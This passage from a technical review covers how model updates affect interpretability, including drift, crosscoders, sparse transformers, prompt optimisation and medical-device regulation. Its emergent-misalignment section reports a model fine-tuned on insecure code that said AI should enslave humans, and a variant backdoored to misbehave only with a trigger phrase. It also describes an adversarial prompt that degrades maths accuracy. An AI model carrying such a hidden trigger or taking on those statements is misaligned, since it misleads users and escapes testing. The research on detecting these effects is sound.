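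That difference might be part of the explanation. Wilam measured individual neurons, while Tsatsos's probes read the *residual stream*, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. If one neuron stops adding something to the sum and another starts adding the same thing, no later layer has to change. But changing the direction that represents French text in the sum would affect every later part of the model that depends on it. Training can therefore probably swap neurons more easily than it can move the directions they write to.

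Wilam found that a linear probe could recognise the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of the three points in training he tested. This shows that the information was still there, but not that a probe trained at the first point would have worked at the last. Small rotations might add up over many updates. If each of ten updates turned a direction by 30° in a new, unrelated way, the original probe would keep only 24% of the signal. Tsatsos tested a single generation of successors, so we can't infer from his results how long a probe would last.

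How much an update matters also depends on what the interpretation is for. A probe that detects harmful requests can often still be used after an update. But someone who wants to change the model by switching off particular neurons should find those neurons again after each update, because the old ones may no longer have much effect.

### Holding the representation still

Engineers could try to prevent drift instead of adjusting to it. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, measured the drawbacks of doing so. They trained an image-recognition network on 20 tasks in a row, each with five new kinds of object. After each task, they recorded the network's activations for the same set of images from the first task. They repeated the experiment with several methods for preventing forgetting.

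*Experience replay* mixes stored examples of the old tasks into the training for the new one, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN's store of road images. This protects the old answers and lets the weights move freely. *Elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC, protects the weights themselves. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving them away from their old values:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2)·(F₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + F₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …)

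Here w₁* is the value of the first weight after training on an old task, F₁ is an estimate of how important that weight was for the task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If there are several old tasks, each adds its own penalty.

Network A shows what happens as the penalty grows. Suppose only its last weight, w, can change, and the customer wants an output of 1 when both inputs are on. The output is then 2 + w, so the new loss is ½(w + 1)² and the penalty is ½λF(w + 2)². Their sum is smallest at w = −(1 + 2λF)/(1 + λF):

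| λF | Last weight | Output with both inputs on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 99 | −1.99 | 0.01 |

With a very strong penalty, an earlier explanation of what the −2 does would still be correct after the update, but only because the update had failed. This example is harder for EWC than usual because the new answer contradicts the old one. But even when the new task is unrelated to the old one, the penalty resists changes to any important weight that the new task needs.

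Si and Qin found the same pattern. With replay, the image network still performed well on its old tasks and learned the new ones, while its representation of the first task drifted steadily. With EWC, the representation hardly moved, but the network learned later tasks poorly. A third method, which trains the network to keep its outputs similar to those of its earlier version, gave results in between. Replay also worked for a second network, which learned 18 short decision and memory tasks. Its accuracy was almost always at least 95%, while the correlation between its first and last patterns of activity on the same test trials fell to 0.59.

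The comparison with EWC is not entirely fair, because the researchers used such a strong penalty that the network could barely learn. In a better test, they trained the image network with replay, stored its activations for the first task, and penalized any later movement away from them. They did not penalize changes to the weights directly. As they strengthened this penalty, the representation drifted less and accuracy on the first task stayed the same, but accuracy on new tasks fell. Since the rest of the method was unchanged, this is fairly direct evidence that keeping an old representation fixed can make a network less able to learn.

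This result doesn't show that drift itself helps learning. Si and Qin point out that the penalty might interfere with learning for other reasons, and that a different penalty might interfere less. *From Weights to Features* (2026) proposes one that limits changes in the units of a sparse autoencoder instead of changes in the weights. The autoencoder is trained on the original model and never updated, so its units serve as a fixed set of coordinates for measuring change. In principle, engineers could use such coordinates to keep a few important features fixed while the rest of the model changes.

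New learning may affect old representations differently in brains than in artificial networks. In Si and Qin's networks, the old representation drifted further with each new task. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice's representation of a familiar environment drifted more slowly if they explored new ones.

### Training on insecure code

In the cases so far, the model's behaviour stayed the same or changed roughly as its developers intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a case in which narrow training had much broader effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant writes code with security flaws it doesn't mention. The examples contained nothing about the model's opinions or goals.

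The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. About 20% of its answers to eight selected open-ended questions were *misaligned*. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

Their control experiments suggest that the code alone didn't cause the effect. It didn't appear in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class. They trained another model on examples that contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

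This is a difficult case for anyone who wants to reuse an interpretation. An engineer deciding what to recheck after the update would naturally start with the parts of the model that deal with code. Little in the training data indicated that the model's answers to philosophical questions needed checking.

Later work suggests that an older interpretation could still have helped. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to study later versions of the model. According to Galichin and colleagues' summary, the base model already had "misaligned persona" features, which became more active with harmful training. If so, the autoencoder already contained the relevant features, and an engineer could have seen the change by measuring their activity before and after the update, but only if the engineer knew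 which of the 2.1 million units to measure.

Some other findings suggest that the effect depends on what was in the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by how closely they were associated with misalignment in models fine-tuned on different harmful data. Three of the top five heads were the same in every model, though this doesn't yet show that they do the same thing in each one.

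*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment, but the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, largely because their answers differed in length from those in the examples that caused it. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence that the effect has a stable signature inside the model. The recurring attention heads are some evidence for such a signature, but researchers would need to replicate that result with controls for features like answer length.

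### Comparing two versions of a model

After an update, researchers can look for what changed instead of interpreting the whole model again. They call this *model diffing*. One of its main tools is the *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each unit has a single strength and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a unit's direction has almost no length for the old model but a substantial length for the new one, the unit might represent something the update introduced.

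*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this conclusion can be wrong. The penalty on active units shrinks a crosscoder's reconstructions, as it does in sparse autoencoders, and a weak feature can disappear completely. Suppose a feature has size 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one. If the penalty takes 0.1 off each, the crosscoder gives 0.9 for the new model and 0 for the old one. The feature then looks new, although the update only made it ten times stronger. This would be a serious mistake for someone who wants to know whether fine-tuning created a dangerous ability or revealed an existing one.

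*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) limits the number of active units instead of penalizing them, and compares models from different developers, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When a unit's description suggests that the models should behave differently, the researchers test this by steering a model with that unit. This check is useful because a difference between two dictionaries may not correspond to a difference in behaviour.

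Narrow fine-tuning presents another problem because it may barely change the model's activations on ordinary text. A crosscoder has to reconstruct all of these activations, so using units to represent the change reduces its error only slightly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to such cases.

Engineers can also make the comparison during fine-tuning. At each saved copy of the model, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures how far the average activations on 115 neutral prompts have moved from the original model's along seven directions that represent traits. A simple statistical model then uses these movements to predict how misaligned the model's answers would be on a test like Betley and colleagues'. The directions come from the original model, so the monitor relies on an interpretation made before the update. If fine-tuning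 rotated those directions far enough, the monitor would become less accurate when the model was changing most.

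## How far a model can be both readable and adaptable

Checking a model after an update would be much less work if people could read the model directly before and after the change. Several designs aim for this, and they differ in which part a person can read, how that part changes, and what the designers give up to keep it readable.

### A curve for each input

An *additive model* gives every named input its own curve and adds up the results:

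score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

If x1 is a patient's age, f1 is a curve showing how risk changes with age. Training can give each curve almost any shape, and a doctor can look at the curves one at a time.

A model that only adds such curves together can't compute XOR. Adding the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives 2b + f1(0) + f1(1) + f2(0) + f2(1), and so does adding the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But XOR requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2. The model minimizes squared error by outputting 0.5 for every input. The usual fix is to add a small table for the pair of inputs, f12(x1, x2), which can store the answers 0, 1, 1 and 0 directly.

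In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used curves and pair tables to predict deaths from pneumonia, with 46 inputs and data on about 14,000 patients. The model's AUROC was about 0.86, slightly better than that of random forests, a less readable method that averages many decision trees. Researchers already knew that the data made asthma look protective, because a rule-learning program had learned that rule in the 1990s. They had then decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same rule, along with similar mistakes that nobody could see. The additive model revealed possible examples of such mistakes, since heart disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, presumably for the same reason as asthma.

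A hospital can correct a model like this by hand. The score is usually the logarithm of the odds, so an asthma term of −0.5 would lower a risk of 10% to 6.3%, and setting the term to zero would restore the 10%. Retraining the model without the asthma input is less safe, because the curve for a related input, such as an inhaler prescription, could lower the predicted risk instead.

To adapt the model, engineers fit the curves to new data and compare each new curve with the old one. This is about as readable as an update can be. The main drawback is that someone has to choose and name the inputs first. An additive model of ALVINN's road images would have 960 curves, one for the brightness of each pixel, and none would mean much, because the same pixel can show road in one image and grass in the next. Combinations of inputs also become too numerous to inspect easily. With 46 inputs there are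 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, so designers usually stop at a limited number of pairs.

### Is the cost in accuracy a myth?

Rudin argues in her 2019 paper on black boxes that people too readily assume a readable model must be less accurate. When the inputs are structured and meaningful, she writes, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once researchers have prepared the data carefully. Readability can also improve accuracy, because researchers who understand a model can notice problems in the data and fix them before the next round of training.

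She also gives a more general reason for optimism. If many different models fit a dataset about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is readable. Underspecification may therefore help designers find readable models. For example, ordinary training favors neither network A nor network B, but a designer could make it favor B, which uses the two pieces that most programmers would choose.

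Critics usually object that most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables, such as criminal records, where the columns already have names. She also discusses images, including a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. A person can see which parts it matched, but an ordinary deep network still computes how similar they are, so only the last step is readable.

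Later evidence on tabular data mostly supports her. In 2024, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. So a bank or hospital with a table of named measurements should try a readable model before accepting an opaque one. We can conclude little from these results about language or vision, where most of what a network has to learn is how to find useful inputs.

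### When "low" stops meaning low

Neuro-fuzzy systems try to combine rules in ordinary words with training by gradient steps. Jang's ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system) of 1993 is the best-known example. A *fuzzy* rule can apply partly. Suppose a watering system has two rules: if the soil moisture is low, water for 80 minutes, and if it is medium, water for 20. A *membership curve* defines each word by giving every moisture level x, in percent, a degree between 0 and 1:

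low(x) = 1 / (1 + ((x − 5)/5)²)

medium(x) = 1 / (1 + ((x − 20)/5)²)

The system then averages the two rules according to how well each one applies:

minutes = (80·low + 20·medium) / (low + medium)

At 5% moisture, "low" applies fully and "medium" applies to a degree of 0.1, which gives 74.5 minutes. The formula is smooth, so training can adjust its numbers the same way it adjusts a network's weights.

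Now the farmer plants a crop that needs steadier watering, with 60 minutes at 5% moisture and 40 minutes at 20%. If training can move only the centres of the two curves, it moves "low" from 5 to 10.6 and "medium" from 20 to 14.4, and both new examples come out exactly right:

| Moisture | Low, before | Medium, before | Minutes, before | Low, after | Medium, after | Minutes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
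| 5% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 74.5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 60 |
| 12.5% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 25.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 40 |

The rules still read "if the moisture is low, water for 80 minutes", but "low" and "medium" no longer describe the soil accurately. Soil at 12.5% moisture now counts as both low and medium to a degree of 0.88, while soil at 5%, which used to define "low", is low only to a degree of 0.44. A farmer who read the rules without checking the curves would misunderstand the system, and might trust it more than a network because the rules appear to be in plain language.

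The farmer could have kept the meaning of "low" by leaving the original curves fixed and changing the rules' outputs from 80 and 20 minutes to 62.2 and 37.8, which fits the new examples just as well. Jang's training procedure would find this solution because it solves for the outputs before it takes a gradient step on the curves. But when changing the outputs alone can't fit the data, the curves start to move too. Engineers can limit how far the curves move or how much they overlap, and whether this reduces accuracy depends on the data.

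The number of rules is a separate problem. If each of ten inputs can be described by one of three words, covering every combination takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. A person could read any one of them, but the whole set would present the same difficulty as XCON's rules.

### A tree copied from a network

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and makes a readable copy of its behavior. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a trained network's outputs. At each branch, it looks for a test that separates inputs for which the network gives different outputs. If too few training examples reach a branch, it generates new inputs that satisfy the branch's conditions and runs the network on them.

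The Next Platform describes a later version, X-TREPAN, from researchers at Chongqing University. X-TREPAN extracts rules using only the network's outputs, so it can work with a network that is already in use. Some other methods need a special kind of network or training procedure. X-TREPAN did better than the original in a few tests, but extraction still became harder as the network grew.

The tree's independence from the weights is also a weakness. For on/off inputs, networks A and B produce the same tree, "if x1 is on, answer 1 only if x2 is off; if x1 is off, answer 1 only if x2 is on", but they disagree when both inputs are half on. The tree describes the network's answers on the inputs someone tested, and it may reveal little about how the network reached them.

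The tree also goes out of date as soon as an update changes the network's answers. After the training step that made network A respond to "at least one input", the old tree is wrong when both inputs are on. The tree never referred to the weights, so the changed weights don't show which branch to correct, and the engineer has to query the network again. Checking the old tree on a sample first can save effort, but it may miss rare changes. If an update changes the answer to one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has less than a 10% chance of including an affected input.

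Rudin's criticism of explaining black boxes also applies here. A copy that agrees with the network on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and a copy that agreed on every case could replace the network.

A company could retrain a network on new data, extract a decision tree that approximates the network, have an expert review the tree, and deploy only the tree. The network would still adapt to new data, and people could read every rule applied to customers. The company would lose any accuracy the tree failed to reproduce and would have to repeat the review after every update. This seems practical for a loan model with twenty inputs, but not for a language model.

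### Networks with most of their connections removed

When a task needs a neural network, designers can try to make the network itself more readable. One way is to limit its connections, because a neuron with only a few has fewer ways to mix unrelated functions. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. The number of weights kept fell gradually during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 remained.

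To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple Python coding tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task to a fixed standard while everything outside it was held at its average activation. When the sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary text, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections.

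The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

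A circuit for nested lists provided a better test, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake. The model must choose between one closing bracket and two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so adding items to a list should dilute the signal and make a nested list look flat. The complete model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

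However, the researchers estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered weights don't form. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Training also has to calculate slopes for the weights that are currently zero, because any of them might become large enough to return.

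Their results show a trade-off between readability and ability. In a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. The trade-off can therefore be eased, but this takes more resources, and the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. Leo Gao, the first author, calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He also considers having to train special models a drawback, but accepts it to get clean circuits.

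It might take less compute to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest doing this only for narrow but important subjects such as deception. Developers would presumably have to check the bridges, and perhaps train new ones, each time they updated the dense model.

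### Are the small circuits real?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with simple English sentences. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was less clear on one of the three tasks. But the circuit search could also find circuits that weren't there. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

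Another of Drori's tests used sentences that mention two people, where the right pronoun refers to the one mentioned first. In the examples used to find the circuits, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right answer 81% of the time, so it must mostly have relied on the person mentioned first. Many of the extracted circuits got these sentences wrong, which suggests that they used the second person's gender. These circuits were small, readable and accurate on the original examples, but they didn't describe how the full model chose pronouns.

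Drori set the activations outside a circuit to zero instead of to their averages, and thinks averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits. The criticism also applies to the search, not to sparse training. Still, it makes the sixteenfold difference harder to interpret, because some of the small circuits may have been easy to find without being what the model uses. The successful prediction about long lists is stronger evidence, because the complete model made the predicted mistake.

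Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined one weight at a time instead of choosing tasks in advance. They removed a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied also had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%.

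In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a reliable rule for when they matter. The share was 1.5% in a dense version of the second model and 0.4% in a small dense model from the Pythia family. Sparsity can give some individual weights a meaning, which they almost never have in a dense network. But these rules explain only when a weight matters, not what it does, and at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no reliable rule.

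### Wide layers with few active neurons

Limiting activations instead of weights may have smaller drawbacks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal at any position in the text. Labels that a language model wrote for 100 of the neurons predicted which passages would activate them with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for a dense model of the same width.

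The model could also reproduce individual predictions with few neurons. For 14 of 15 test prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to recover 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12. Drori's results are a reason for caution here too, because this search also switched off everything outside the circuit.

The main drawback was width, because the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each of its neurons combined the functions of about 150 sparse neurons. In this model, at least, doing the same work with fewer neurons made them polysemantic. This fits superposition better than Cammarata's account, but the researchers forced the compression, and an ordinary network might not develop the same arrangement on its own.

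They also estimated from 35 models that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a network about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. That is a modest increase if it holds for larger models, but all 35 were tiny by current standards. The benefits of sparsity also depend on its kind and on the network. In some pruned vision models, circuits had fewer connections, but individual neurons and features became no clearer.

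These experiments measured how readable the models were, not how well they adapted to later updates. An engineer can train a sparse network further in the usual way, but has to decide whether an update may add connections. The readable structure restricts adaptation only if the engineer insists on keeping it. Suppose a network outputs 1 when x1 is on and has no connection from x2. Training only the existing connections can't make it compute the XOR of x1 and x2, because x2 can't affect the output. An update that adds connections could succeed, but then someone would have to work out the circuit again.

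### Changing the text instead of the weights

Language models offer a different way to adapt, because a change in their input can do the work of a change in their weights. A small network can show how. Add a third input, m, and a third hidden neuron to network A:

h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 + m − 2)

y = h1 − 2·h2 + h3

When m is 0, h3 stays off and the network computes XOR as before. When m is 1, h3 adds 1 if both inputs are on, so the output is 1 whenever at least one input is on. Meeting the customer's new request now requires changing only one readable number, m, and changing it back restores the old behaviour exactly.

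But changing m can only produce behaviors that the weights allow. No value of m makes the network detect "both inputs are on", because the output with one input on is always at least 1. The meaning of m also depends on the weights. Setting m to 2 makes the output 2 whenever any input is on, which nobody could predict from the value of m alone.

For a language model, the text might be an instruction, a few worked examples or a document that a search system retrieves. It might also be a *memory file*, where the system writes notes during one task and reads them before the next. An employee can adapt a system that answers questions about company policy by replacing the policy document. A colleague can then compare the two versions line by line, as they would with a rule in an expert system.

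Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, compare adapting a model through text in its prompt with training extra weights. People can read and edit the text, and it works even for models whose weights are secret. However, the model has to process the text again with every request, so long instructions take more time and memory, and small changes in wording or example order can affect the results. They also describe a method in between, which adds a learned list of numbers to the model's activations. It can need far fewer numbers than LoRA fine-tuning, but they are no easier to read than weights.

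### How much text can do

People don't have to write the text themselves. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, revises prompts automatically:

1. It runs the system on a few examples and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools and any feedback, such as error messages from a compiler.
2. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and proposes a new prompt.
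3. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one example, so that it doesn't keep polishing a single idea.

The revised prompts contain advice that a person can check. For example, one system searches for documents twice to answer a question, and its original prompt contained only an instruction to write the second search query. The revised prompt includes instructions to look for what the first search missed. It also includes a specific case: if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

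The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights to make its better-scoring answers more likely. These are the scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

| Task | Original | Weights trained with GRPO | Prompt revised with GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
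| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA also needed far fewer attempts at the tasks, about 1,800 to 7,100 compared with 24,000 for GRPO. It did worse only on competition mathematics, where a six-point difference is about two of the 30 problems. The largest gains came on tasks where a person could also have written down a useful strategy, such as what to search for next. It is harder to write short advice that makes someone good at mathematics.

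Text developed with one model can also improve another, even when the first model's trained weights could not be copied into the second. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs for an unfamiliar AMD chip. Without help, its programs used an average of 4% of the chip's capacity. The average rose to 16% when a search system supplied passages from technical manuals, and to 27% with a single prompt from GEPA and no manuals. The model's weights were the same in every case.

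### Readable text, unreadable reader

People may be able to read a change to a prompt without being able to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt still described the task correctly, but it also mentioned that honey never spoils, the Nile is very long and dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most cases the model ended its response by copying the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

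A reviewer reading this prompt would probably have thought it odd but harmless. The researchers understood its effect only by looking at the model's answers, and even then they could describe the mistake better than they could explain it. XCON applied its rules through a fixed procedure that its programmers understood. A language model applies its instructions through billions of weights, so reading the instructions is only a first step towards knowing what the system will do.

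A text memory file that gains a few lines after every task could eventually have the same problem as XCON's thousands of rules, with newer notes contradicting older ones. Maintainers could at least find and delete the contradictions. They would still have to test the system after each change, and an update to the weights could change how the model responds to every line.

### Using text and weights together

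*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the GEPA researchers, states that text alone typically can't match the gains from changing a model's weights. GEPA's results might suggest that weight training is no longer necessary, but the two studies are probably compatible. GRPO had a fixed budget of attempts in the earlier study, while the later one continued weight training for up to 1,500 steps or until the scores stopped rising. Changing the weights seems to produce larger gains when there is enough training, though changing the text seems to help sooner.

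The later study alternated between revising a small set of prompts with GEPA and using those prompts to train the weights for a few steps with reinforcement learning. On three tasks, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores to estimate where each method would level off. The estimates for the combination were 47% on predicting the output of code, 49% on mathematics and 25% on checking difficult claims, compared with 43%, 46% and 17% for weight training alone.

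The combined method also preserved the model's ability to learn. After a model had learned mathematics through weight training alone, its accuracy at checking claims fell to nearly zero during training on that task and stayed there. A model that had learned mathematics with the combined method learned to check claims about as well as the original model did, probably because temporary, task-specific advice could go into the prompts, which left less for the weights to store.

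This is the most promising result for anyone who wants a model to be both readable and adaptable, because part of the adaptation is in plain text and the opaque part changes less. At the same score, the combined method's output probabilities were up to 70% closer to the original model's, measured by KL divergence. A smaller change might also keep old probes and labels accurate for longer. But KL divergence compares only outputs, and Wilam's code model kept replacing the neurons behind its constructs long after its behaviour had settled. Researchers could test whether probes last longer by training one copy of a model with each method and applying the same old probes to both.

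## How regulators treat models that change after approval

Nobody can yet tell from a large network's weights whether an update has made it worse. When deciding whether hospitals may use a new version, regulators in the United States and the European Union mostly judge the model by its behaviour. They let the manufacturer describe future changes before approval, along with the tests that each new version must pass.

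### Locked models and models that keep learning

A *locked* model keeps the same weights after approval until its manufacturer replaces them. A model that *continues to learn* adjusts itself to new data during use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the difference partly as a matter of degree. A device updated once a year is still mostly locked, while another might adapt continuously. The FDA also distinguishes automatic updates from those that a person reviews first.

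*AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after approval, reports that manufacturers generally lock devices that use machine learning once they have approval, and that the FDA had authorised over 1,500 such devices by June 2026. Locking keeps the evidence simple, because doctors use the same version that was tested. But *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of planned changes to EU law, describes how a locked model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change.

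### The American change control plan

A US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a network often could. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews and authorises together with the device. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as the more tentative-sounding but also final FDA version of December 2024:

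- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on more data to reduce false alarms. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether they are automatic, and whether every hospital gets the same one.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the pass marks for each test.
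- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The 2024 version goes into most detail on testing. Developers should have no access to the test data during retraining, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could be one percentage point less sensitive, ten updates could lose ten points without any of them failing.

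The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they reuse. Suppose a retrained model that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing a test for improvement by luck. If a manufacturer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If a version misses its pass mark because of the change itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

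None of this requires anyone to understand what the network has learned. The FDA asks for a description of the model and reasons for any change to its architecture, but it doesn't ask which features the trained network relies on.

Fibresolve, software for diagnosing the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is an authorised device with such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers retrained it under the plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that it identifies, and *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups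 of patients, since results for a small group can decline while the average stays good.

### Changes outside the plan

A plan covers only the changes it lists, and only if the manufacturer follows the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the plan for software that analyses skin lesions allows additional smartphone cameras of a certain quality, so the manufacturer can add two new phones without new authorisation. The manufacturer would need new authorisation to use a heat-sensing camera, or to offer the software directly to patients instead of doctors.

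Another hypothetical device sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to improve its sensitivity. The sensitivity stays the same, but the manufacturer notices that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. Advertising this ability would require a new authorisation, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Training can also give real networks abilities that their developers did not intend, and the developers may not notice them.

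In a third example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different standard for deciding which settings were correct. The retraining was planned, but the different standard departs from the protocol, so the FDA would want to review the change. Releasing such a change without authorisation would generally put the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA could have it seized.

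The FDA is open to plans for automatic updates, but recognises that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the device can change. Updates that differ between hospitals also make the network harder to interpret, because a study of one hospital's version may not apply to the others.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and AI that is either a certain kind of regulated product, as many medical devices are, or a safety component of one. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some products, an independent body must carry out the assessment.

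Under the EU's AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes as a change that may affect whether the system complies with the Act, or a change in its intended purpose. Article 43, reproduced in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

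According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes has to be for the exception to apply. It is also unclear how the exception applies to a network that its manufacturer retrains by hand, because the recital describes continuing to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Such a network may not need the exception, though. The Act's definition of substantial modification covers only changes that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, so a planned retraining would probably fall outside it.

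Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any changes to the system that the provider decided on in advance. A hospital should therefore know how its software may change, but the provider doesn't have to explain what each part of the network does.

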